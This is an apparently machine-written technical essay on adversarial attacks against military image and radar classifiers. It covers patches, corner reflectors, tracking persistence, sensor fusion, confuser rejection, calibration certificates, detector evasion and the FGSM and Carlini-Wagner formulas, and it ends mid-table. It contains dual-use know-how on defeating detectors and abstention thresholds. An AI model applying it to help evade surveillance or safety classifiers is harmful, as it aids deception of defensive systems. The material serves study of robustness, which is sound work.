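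Two tests from 2026 gave different results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed roof patches, slightly smaller than RAND's, from about 40 m and 60 m (130 and 200 ft). The patches cut an older detector's score for the vehicle to between 20% and 75% of normal. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from printed decals, although their test could not exclude a success rate as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% their simulation had predicted. RAND's height limit therefore no longer holds as a general rule, but it is still difficult to make patterns that work on screen also work on a vehicle. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) likewise found that practical patterns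 hide vehicles less well than unconstrained ones.

### Cheaper ways to hide

A deceiver also needs a reason to choose a computed pattern over other methods. Hartnett and colleagues cite an example from Gilmer and colleagues in which an attacker could fool a stop-sign detector with a computed sticker, but could also put a bag over the sign.

RAND's radar experiment tested one of these simple alternatives, the corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends radar pulses straight back and shows up as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues added simulated foot-wide reflectors to radar images of military vehicles. With a reflector on each vehicle, the detector's mAP fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its mAP on such images rose to 56%.

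The recovery shows how quickly a defender can neutralise a trick it has seen. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a vehicle entirely, so it is unclear whether the retrained detector could cope with them. The defender also has to notice the trick first, which the researchers concede is hard when its only effect is that the detector reports nothing. A bright spot in a radar image does at least attract an analyst's attention.

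The most direct comparison with ordinary methods used sound recordings. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. A computed attack reduced this to 70%, but adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison somewhat favours the simple methods, because the computed attack was designed for software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers.

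RAND excluded attacks on the digital image itself because they require breaking into the defender's network, where an intruder could do worse things. But Zhang and colleagues also note that subtle changes to the data would let the intruder stay in the network. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also states that attacks from academic papers may fail in the field, and that cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical for someone with access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, called strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. How far an enemy can alter a digital image therefore depends heavily on the network's security, which a test of the classifier doesn't measure.

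### One sighting every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a very good pattern would fail on video. Suppose it hides a vehicle in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the average time between sightings is

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 30} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

They consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle. On the same assumptions, the chance that the pattern works in all 300 frames of a ten-second clip is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. They describe the 3.3 seconds as a prediction of their experiment, but they assumed the 99%, and they also assumed, in a note to the report, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

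A detector's misses are unlikely to be independent from frame to frame when the pattern is fixed. Two consecutive frames, a thirtieth of a second apart, show the same paint from nearly the same angle in the same light, so a pattern that defeats the detector in one will probably defeat it in the next. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) found the independence assumption unrealistic even for self-driving cars that nobody is attacking. In their example, a tracking program gives a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and then a detector with a 5% miss rate misses the car three times in a row. The car is still there, but the calculated probability falls to 11% if the program treats misses as independent, compared with 87.5% if it accounts for their tendency to persist.

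A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the pattern succeed or fail for a fixed stretch of time, and then redraw the outcome with the same 99% chance of success. The share of frames in which the vehicle is hidden stays at 99% throughout:

| Outcome changes every | Average time between sightings | Chance of no sighting in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 3.3 seconds | 5% |
| Second | 100 seconds | 90% |
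| 10 seconds | about 17 minutes | 99% |

A drone that passes over in ten seconds would probably detect the vehicle if errors are independent, but would probably miss it if each error lasts a second or more.

But longer failures are more useful to the defender when they occur. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes common settings for tracking software at 30 frames a second. The software starts a track after about 6 frames of steady detection and drops it after 60 frames without any. If errors are independent, the chance of six sightings in six given frames is $0.01^6$, or one in a trillion, so a standard tracker would discard RAND's lone sightings as noise. A failure that lasts a second provides 30 frames in a row, which is more than enough to start a track.

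The same settings help the defender if the software is already tracking the vehicle, since the pattern then has to work for 60 consecutive frames before the software drops the vehicle. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial cars similarly retain a detected sign until they pass it. But an attacker can also target the tracking itself. Jia and colleagues edited video so that the detector's box shifted sideways, and altering two or three frames was enough, on average, to send the track off in the wrong direction.

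Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed adversarial stop signs that detectors missed in up to 71% of frames. In simulation, no car ran past the stop line, because the tracker always picked up the sign in time. This gives RAND less support than it seems to, because the simulation dropped detections at random and so assumed much the same independence between frames. In their road measurements, failures clustered by distance. With one pattern, the detector found the sign in 38% of frames at 20–25 m, 90% at 15–20 m and all of them at 5–15 m. A car driving towards the sign soon leaves the range where the pattern works, but a drone circling at a constant height might stay within it. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to take account of the whole car, violations rose by around 70%.

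Patterns can also be designed to have a steady effect across frames. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes a detector that combines successive frames, which filtered out earlier patterns whose effect flickered but not a pattern whose effect was steady. To settle the question for a military detector, a tester would need to measure how long the vehicle stays hidden without interruption. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) measures this for a pedestrian filmed from a moving car, but RAND did not measure it for the Jeep.

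### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, or combining the reports of several kinds of sensor, because a printed patch has no effect on radar and a corner reflector has little effect on a camera. They also suggest running detectors on the same image at several sizes, since a patch that works at one scale seldom works at another.

How well a group of sensors resists deception depends heavily on the rule for combining their reports. Suppose a camera, a radar and a signals receiver each miss a vehicle 10% of the time, independently. Under a majority vote, the system misses it 2.8% of the time. If a patch blinds the camera completely, both other sensors must detect the vehicle, and the system misses it 19% of the time, more often than the radar would alone. If one report is enough, the system misses only 1% even with the camera blinded, but a decoy then has to fool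 only one sensor, and RAND left decoys out.

Zhang and colleagues studied sensor fusion through an accident rather than an experiment. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. By the researchers' count, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. They recommend a continuously updated model of the objects in a scene that persists when an object's label changes. The case shows that sensors can fail together even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

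Cross-checking can work even with one camera. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a printed stop sign fooled an object detector at 20 and 25 m, but a second network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still detected the sign, and the disagreement exposed the attack. However, the pattern's designers had optimised it only against the detector, and an adaptive attacker would optimise against both networks.

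### Finding the patch instead of the vehicle

A brightly coloured patch may also reveal the object it is meant to hide. In a study for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten published patches into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* reports that the detector achieved an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of patches found. In a blog post, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten concluded that it hardly matters whether such patches confuse an aircraft detector if they are so easy to spot.

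However, the detector had trained on the same ten patches. Van Etten then computed 24 new patches to hide vehicles in drone images and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The patches lowered the average F1 score for detecting vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector averaged 0.68. By this measure, patches were about 24% easier to find than uncovered vehicles.

Two black-and-white patches escaped detection, with F1 scores of only 0.13 and 0.12. One of them was also the best of the 24 at hiding vehicles, cutting the F1 score for vehicle detection to 0.25. Van Etten attributes the escapes largely to how little the two resembled the patches used in training. Like other classifiers, a patch detector can score well on familiar data and still miss unfamiliar patterns, which an enemy can look for. All of these patches were digital, so the tests don't show how visible a weathered print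 would be. An enemy could also lay out patches with no vehicles under them, and an analyst would have to spend time on each one the software flagged.

### How much benign calibration is still worth

If enemies can seldom alter what a camera records, most pictures in the field resemble the benign test, and calibration measured there still means something. Take the answers given at confidence $p$ by a classifier that is calibrated on benign data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of them that come from pictures the enemy has effectively altered, and let the rest follow the benign distribution. Even if every altered picture gets a wrong label,

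$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)(1-p) + \varepsilon$$

At a confidence of 0.95, the error rate rises from 5% to at most 6% if the enemy alters one picture in a hundred, and to at most 14.5% if it alters one in ten. This limit holds even for pictures that never occur in benign data, unlike a limit on how much more common each case becomes.

Field conditions limit only the average error rate, though. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers with 0.95 confidence, and 95% of them would normally be right. Perhaps ten concern missile launchers. An enemy who disguises only those ten alters 1% of the pictures, and the overall error rate stays below 6% even if the classifier gets every launcher wrong. RAND's own scenario, with its single high-value vehicle, is an extreme case.

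RAND's experiments don't give a value for $\varepsilon$ either. Zhang and colleagues measured whether detectors found and labeled vehicles, but did not check whether confidence matched accuracy. A patch that leaves the bounding box in place may still lower its confidence score from 0.9 to 0.6, or raise the score of a wrong label.

The argument from cost implies that a sensible enemy will use nets and tarpaulins, because they are cheaper than computed patterns. But these also change the image that the classifier receives. They depend much less on fine detail than a printed pattern does, so height is less of an obstacle to them. They are easier for the defender to prepare for, because they already exist. A tester can buy a net, hang it over a truck and add the photographs to the test set, which isn't possible with a pattern that the enemy has yet to compute.

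## The view that classifiers can be built to lose confidence when deceived

Engineers can train a classifier on photographs of known deceptions, such as a truck under a net. Some researchers also try to make the classifier give low confidence by default to any deception, including kinds it has never seen. They train it to give low scores to unknown objects or altered pictures, and they try to prove limits on how far small alterations can distort the scores. If this works, deceptive images score below an abstention threshold and go to an analyst for review.

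### Rejecting vehicles that are not on the list

In confuser rejection, the radar version of this idea, the recogniser should name the vehicles on its target list and reject all others. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025), Conor Flynn of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and two colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried this with ten kinds of target. They used three other kinds as confusers in training, without giving the networks their names, and kept the remaining kinds out of training so that the test included confusers the networks had never seen.

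Just before its output layer, each network reduces a picture to 128 numbers, called features. The feature magnitude, $\|F\|$, is the square root of the sum of the features' squares. The output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If all the features are near zero, the logits are close to those constants, and if the constants are similar, no class gets a high share.

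The objectosphere loss, which Dhamija and colleagues devised, pushes confusers towards that state and targets away from it:

$$\text{loss} = J_E + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \|F\|,\, 0)^2 & \text{for a target} \\ \|F\|^2 & \text{for a confuser} \end{cases}$$

For a target, $J_E$ is the negative logarithm of the share given to the correct class. For a confuser, it is the average of the negative logarithms of all the classes' shares, which is lowest when the shares are equal. Flynn and colleagues set $\xi$, the magnitude that targets should reach, to 50, and $\lambda$ is a weight. At a magnitude of 30, a target adds $400\lambda$ to the loss and a confuser adds $900\lambda$. In use, the system rejects any picture whose magnitude falls below a cut-off, even if its softmax confidence is high.

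The team trained 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then averaged their outputs and magnitudes. They trained the networks mostly on images simulated from 3D models, plus at most 250 real radar images.

| Networks | Real training images | AUROC | Accuracy on targets alone | Overall accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43% | 41% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.797 | 35% | 32% |
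| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86% | 71% |
| 25 | 250 | 0.952 | 92% | 74% |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen target has a higher magnitude than a randomly chosen confuser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last column, rejecting a confuser counts as a correct answer. The team also tried combining all 25 outputs with a small extra network instead of averaging them. This raised the overall accuracy to 76% and left the AUROC almost unchanged.

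About a quarter of the final answers were still wrong, despite an AUROC of 0.952. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to confusers that passed the cut-off and were classified as one of two particular targets. An enemy who learned which two would know which vehicles to imitate. Raising the cut-off would catch more confusers but also reject more real targets.

Ensembling helped only when the networks were trained on some real images. Without any, an ensemble of 25 networks did worse than a single network. This matters because an engineer preparing for an enemy's inflatable decoys may have only simulations of them.

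These confusers were other vehicles that resemble the targets only by accident. A maker of radar decoys, by contrast, tries to reproduce a real tank's signal, and the closer the copy, the closer its features and their magnitude will be to the tank's. The experiment therefore supports the constructive view for an unfamiliar lorry, but it gives at most an optimistic upper limit on how well such a classifier would handle a good decoy.

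### Training confidence to fall as a picture changes

The standard defence against computed attacks is adversarial training, in which engineers alter training pictures to fool the network as it learns and teach it to give the correct label anyway. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this protects only against the kind and size of change used in training. They reason that the network learns to be highly confident even at the largest of those changes, and cannot meaningfully extend that confidence to larger ones. Their method teaches the network to become less certain as the change grows.

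Suppose there are $K$ classes, $\delta$ is the change to a picture, and $\epsilon$ is the largest shift of any pixel value allowed in training. Instead of a label that puts all the weight on the correct class, the network gets a mixture as its goal. The correct class receives

$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

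and each other class receives $(1-\lambda)/K$. Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest shift of any pixel value in the picture. With ten classes, the goal for the correct class falls steeply:

| Size of the change, as a share of ε | 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the network should give the correct class | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

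Half of each training batch consists of unaltered pictures, so the network still learns to assign those high confidence. For each picture in the other half, the training program searches for the change that gives some wrong label the highest confidence. The hope is that the network will also give low confidence scores to pictures altered in ways not used in training.

Stutz and colleagues ran their tests on pictures of house numbers and the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. They set the abstention threshold to reject at most 1% of the unaltered pictures that the network labelled correctly, then measured the error rate among the attacked pictures that passed. Their own attacks were adaptive because they maximised the network's confidence.

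| Attack | House numbers: ordinary / adversarial / confidence-calibrated training | CIFAR-10: ordinary / adversarial / confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind and size as in training | 99.9% / 56.0% / 39.1% | 100% / 62.7% / 68.4% |
| Same kind, twice the size | 100% / 88.4% / 53.1% | 100% / 93.7% / 92.4% |
| Ten pixels, changed freely | 83.7% / 73.6% / 3.5% | 84.7% / 74.4% / 23.0% |
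| Border three pixels wide, changed freely | 78.7% / 33.6% / 3.7% | 96.7% / 78.7% / 66.1% |

The gains against unfamiliar attacks are large on house numbers but much smaller on photographs. Of these attacks, the border attack is the most like a printed patch, because it can make any change within a limited area. On CIFAR-10, two-thirds of the answers that passed the confidence threshold under this attack were still wrong.

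The figures also depend on how hard the attacker tries. On house numbers, the most successful single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%. The 39.1% in the table comes from running 84 searches and counting a picture as an error if any of them succeeded. Testing with only one search would have made the network look considerably safer than it was.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested confidence-calibrated training against stronger attacks. They counted a failure if the attacker got a wrong label accepted or if the network mishandled the unaltered picture. On CIFAR-10, the method did worse than ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold, failing on 72% of pictures compared with 50%.

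Their other result is worse for an army that relies on abstention. They also counted a failure if an attacker could make the network abstain with a very small change, at most 5% of the permitted size and less than one brightness level out of 255. By this measure, confidence-calibrated training failed on every CIFAR-10 picture, as the steep fall in the table above would suggest. An enemy who cannot get a false label accepted may still be able to lower the network's confidence in correct labels, and so send analysts more pictures than they can review.

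*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) makes a more general criticism, that the training acts on the true class while the confidence used is that of the highest-scoring class. The intended link between the two may not hold when the highest-scoring class is wrong, as it is when a classifier is deceived.

Chen and colleagues propose a different test, which alters the picture in ten small steps, each in the direction that most weakens its label. If the label changes along the way, the system rejects the picture as too close to the boundary between two classes. An attacker therefore needs a picture whose wrong label survives all ten steps. This method had the lowest failure rates in their CIFAR-10 comparison, but the rates were still about 43% for attacks of the size used in training and 78% for attacks twice as large. The ten steps also multiply the computing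 time for each picture, which could matter on a small drone.

### Proofs about calibration under attack

Tests like these show only that particular attacks failed. A mathematical certificate would cover every change up to a stated size, including those made by attacks not yet invented. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, by Cornelius Emde and four colleagues, extends certification from labels to calibration.

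The method Emde and colleagues use assumes two guarantees for each test picture. For every change of size up to $R$, the label must stay the same and the confidence must stay between known lower and upper limits, $l$ and $u$. To get these guarantees, they use smoothing, which runs the classifier on many copies of the picture with random noise added (100,000 in their work) and combines the answers. The combined answer changes only slowly as the picture changes, so they can calculate limits on it.

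They then ask how bad calibration could become if an attacker altered every picture in the test set. One measure is the Brier score, here the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since the attacker cannot change any label, the worst case is easy to find. Every right answer drops to its lower limit and every wrong answer rises to its upper limit:

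$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right)$$

For example, a classifier might give two answers at 0.9 confidence, one right and one wrong. If an attack can move each confidence only within the range 0.8 to 0.95, the Brier score is 0.41 before the attack and at most 0.47 after it.

The worst expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to find because ECE sorts answers into groups. A small change in an answer's score can move it into another group, where its error no longer cancels an opposite one. Emde and colleagues therefore search over the scores and the groupings together. Their search is approximate and may miss the true maximum, so it gives a good estimate of the worst case but not a proven upper bound. A simpler search they tried found a maximum as much as 0.2 lower.

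On CIFAR-10, the worst expected calibration error (ECE) found for adversarially trained networks was 11% at a radius of 0.05, 28% at 0.2 and 56% at 1.0. Training the networks against calibration attacks lowered the error at 1.0 to 47%.

Even a radius of 1.0 is small. The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can either shift every value by about 4.6 of the 255 brightness levels or take a single value from darkest to brightest.

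Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, offer a cheaper certificate that works on an existing classifier without noise or retraining. They tested it on medical images. For each group of answers with similar confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy under attack should be at most

$$\text{gap on clean data} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + L R$$

where $m$ is the number of pictures in the group, $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error (5%), and $L$ is the steepest rate at which confidence changes with the picture. For a group of 500 pictures with a clean gap of 0.03, the middle term is 0.06. If $L$ is 1.5 and the radius is 0.1, the last term is 0.15, so the total is 0.24. With only 50 pictures in the group, the middle term alone would be 0.19.

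This is not a proof, because Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L$ from the slope at the test picture, and the slope may be steeper a short distance away. The middle term also accounts only for sampling error, although an attack can lower accuracy by changing labels. In groups with confidence above 0.5, this omission does no harm if $L$ is correct, since a label that keeps more than half of the total confidence still ranks first. In lower groups, the formula does not limit how far accuracy can fall.

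In tests at a radius of 0.1, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups when the new images came from the same source as the old ones. For the two smaller of the three main networks, it was on average 0.32 to 0.50 away from the measured gap, too far to help an operator much. With an older type of network, the bound held for only 23% to 57% of the groups on scans that differed from the earlier data, even though nobody had chosen those scans to deceive the network.

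### Why a repainted vehicle lies outside the certificate

Both certificates start from benign test pictures with known labels and cover only pictures close to those. Suppose a vehicle fills 100 pixels of a CIFAR-10-sized picture, and new paint shifts each of the three colour values of those pixels by 0.3. The size of the change is

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{100 \times 3} \approx 5.2$$

Emde and colleagues stop at a radius of 2.5 for smaller pictures and 3.0 for larger photographs. In a sharper image the vehicle fills more pixels, so the same coat of paint counts as an even larger change. A net or a tarpaulin would usually exceed the radius too, because it also changes many pixels.

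A decoy is different because the camera takes an accurate photograph of an inflatable tank, and there is no original picture that the enemy altered. If the classifier labels that photograph "tank", a certificate computed around it would guarantee only that small changes to the photograph would not change the wrong label.

Conformal prediction also has a mathematical guarantee, and it has a similar gap. It gives a set of labels instead of a single label, and a large set signals doubt. An engineer takes held-out pictures with known labels and scores each as 1 minus the share that the classifier gave to the true label. With 99 such pictures and a goal of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new picture contains every label with a share of at least 0.3. The true label will then be in the set at least 90% of the time on average, however the classifier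 works.

The guarantee requires that the new picture and the held-out ones be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. An enemy who alters the new picture breaks this condition. If the altered tank gets a share of 0.99 for "car", the set contains only "car" and looks certain. For a decoy, the true answer is missing from the list of labels, so no set can contain it. The set may be empty, which would be a useful warning, but this isn't guaranteed. Emde and colleagues cite attempts to combine conformal sets with certified classifiers, but the result would again apply only to small changes.

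### Attackers who know about the detector

The main objection to this view comes from the history of attack detectors, programs that try to recognise an altered picture so that the system can withhold its answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and defeated them all.

Carlini and Wagner distinguished three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who has full access to it, and one who knows how the defenders trained it but has to practise on a copy. A detector by Grosse and colleagues added an extra class, "attacked", to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the pictures made by an attacker who was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the defended network, this time avoiding the extra class too. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the picture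 grew by only about 10%.

On CIFAR-10, the detector performed poorly even against an attacker who didn't know about it. It caught 70% of attacks but raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary pictures. Of the ten detectors, five added no protection against an attacker with full access and three added a little. The other two helped only on simple pictures such as digits.

A confidence threshold, below which the system withholds its answer, has the same weakness. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how far the wrong label's logit should lead the others, and an attacker who knows about the threshold can set a larger lead.

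*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for the failures. Suppose a detector labels an unaltered picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. Then one can build a classifier that never abstains and correctly labels every picture within $\epsilon/2$ of the unaltered one.

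The construction starts with a picture that an attacker has altered by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the picture, the construction uses its label. Otherwise, it searches all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search must succeed because the unaltered original, which the detector accepts, is within that distance. Any picture it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, so its label is correct.

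The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is useful for checking claims. One detector supposedly coped with 75% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier could cope with 75% at 1.45, but the best known classifier managed 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. It is more plausible that their designers had tested against weak attacks than that they had made a breakthrough without noticing.

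Confidence-calibrated adversarial training passes this check, and the claim made for it is believable because it is modest. On CIFAR-10 it handled roughly a third of pictures, while the best classifiers handled about 79% when the perturbations were half as large.

The pattern had changed little by May 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. It cites attacks that broke seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference and all thirteen in a later survey. Adversarial training has held up, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, and its protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

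### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Many newer detectors use the activity in a network's inner layers instead of its final scores. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, compare this activity with what is typical for the label the network assigned. If a network labels a tank "car", the activity in its earlier layers should be less typical of a car.

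They tried four standard attacks on two networks. Their detector distinguished attacked pictures from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.95. Softmax confidence did about as well when an attack stopped just past the boundary between two labels, but for the two attacks that pushed further, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. The detector is real progress over the confidence score, but at a cut-off that kept 95% of correct answers, it still missed between 23% and 77% of the attacked pictures, depending on the attack and the network. All four attacks were aimed at the classifier alone, so these figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists.

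*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests a detector for attacks on models that handle both pictures and text. The tests include attacks of a kind the detector was not trained on, at a cut-off meant to flag 2% of clean pictures. This is fairer than reusing the training attacks, but still much easier to pass than an adaptive test, because an unfamiliar attack isn't necessarily designed to evade the detector.

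Some designers now test their detectors against adaptive attackers. *USAD* (2026) compares a set of incoming pictures with a set of clean ones. Its test attack had full access to both the classifier and the detector, and searched for changes that raised the classifier's error while keeping the detection score low. The final evaluation of *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, also uses attacks that target both the classifier and the detector.

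An adaptive test is only as good as the attack it uses, though. Tramèr gives the example of a detector for handwritten digits that, in its designers' adaptive test, supposedly caught nearly all changes up to a distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced a 3 with a real 8, an obvious option that the designers' attack had missed.

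*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that watches for a series of similar pictures from one user, a sign that the user is searching for one the classifier gets wrong. An adaptive attack evaded the detector, but only by adding so much noise that the researchers no longer considered the attack useful. The noise would matter less to an army, since nobody expects military paint to be invisible. An enemy that captured a drone could also search on its copy of the classifier without alerting anyone.

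### How much of the objection applies in the field

Defenders of the constructive view can reply that most of these failures involve an attacker who can compute how each pixel affects the detector. Someone hanging a net or sewing an inflatable tank usually can't. Tramèr's proof doesn't apply to such attackers either, because it requires a measure of distance in which two steps of $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, lacks this property. A detector of printed patterns or decoys could therefore succeed without implying that an implausibly good classifier exists.

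The reply removes a reason for pessimism, but it isn't evidence that such detectors work. The radar study comes closest to providing that evidence, but its confusers were not designed to get past the classifier. An adaptive test of confuser rejection would not need computed patterns. A team could build several inflatables, record the feature magnitude of each on a copy of the system, and keep the one that scores highest. An enemy with a captured system would choose a decoy this way, but Flynn and colleagues measured how well their networks reject the average confuser.

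## How confident the errors from small digital changes are

An attacker who can edit the image file can search much more finely than one choosing among inflatable decoys. A program can make changes to every pixel that are too small to see, then measure their effect on the network's output. With full access to an undefended network, such an attack nearly always changes the label. Whether the wrong label gets high confidence depends mainly on when the search stops. At the first wrong label, confidence is usually low enough for an abstention threshold to reject the answer, but continuing the search can usually push confidence close to 1.

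### How many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method. It starts from a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$. The loss $J(x, y)$ is high when the network gives the correct label a small share. Its gradient $\nabla_x J$ contains one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. The method keeps only the signs of these numbers and shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$:

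$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr)$$

The attacker makes each pixel brighter or darker, whichever raises the network's loss. This takes only one gradient calculation, of the kind engineers use to train networks. The attacker needs access to the network itself for this, so it is a white-box attack.

A simple classifier shows why such small shifts can matter. Suppose it decides whether a picture of 100 × 100 pixels shows a tank. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds the results to get a logit $z$. The probability of "tank" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a picture of a truck with a logit of −2 has a 12% probability of being classed as a tank.

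The attacker now raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, the logit rises by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 5$$

The change raises the classifier's score for "tank" from −2 to +3, and the probability it assigns to "tank" from 12% to 95%. No pixel's brightness changes by more than about 2.5 of the 255 levels.

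Random noise of the same size would barely change the logit, because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.05, randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.01 typically shifts the logit by only 0.05, a hundredth as much as the computed change does. A classifier can therefore handle grainy images well and still fail on a computed change no larger than the grain.

| Change per pixel | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
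|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Probability of "tank" | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.97% |

A weighted sum shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same explanation to hold, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. The networks it tested were less linear along the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than along random directions. Stronger attacks account for this nonlinearity by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. The standard version, projected gradient descent, also keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

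### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

In the table above, the label changes at 0.004 per pixel, which is about one brightness level. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change stops there, at a probability of about 50%. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents an attack of this kind, designed to measure how robust networks are. The attack treats the network as linear around the current picture, takes the shortest step to the boundary with another label, and repeats this until the label changes.

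Confidence has to be low on the boundary between two labels. Both labels have the same share there, and since all shares add up to 1, neither can exceed 0.5. With ten classes, the top share could be as low as 0.1. A system that withholds answers below 0.7 would reject practically every picture from an attack that stops there, however overconfident the network is elsewhere.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, let the attacker choose how far past the boundary to go. Their search looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

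$$\|\delta\|^2 + c \cdot \max\Bigl(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ for the altered picture, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $c$ is a weight. The second term shrinks as the logit of $t$ pulls ahead of the others, until its lead reaches the margin $\kappa$. After that, a bigger lead earns nothing and the search only tries to make the change smaller.

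The margin limits the confidence from both sides. If $t$ leads the runner-up by exactly $\kappa$ and there are $K$ classes, then

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}} \;\le\; \text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa}}$$

| Margin κ | Lowest confidence, 10 classes | Lowest confidence, 1,000 classes | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
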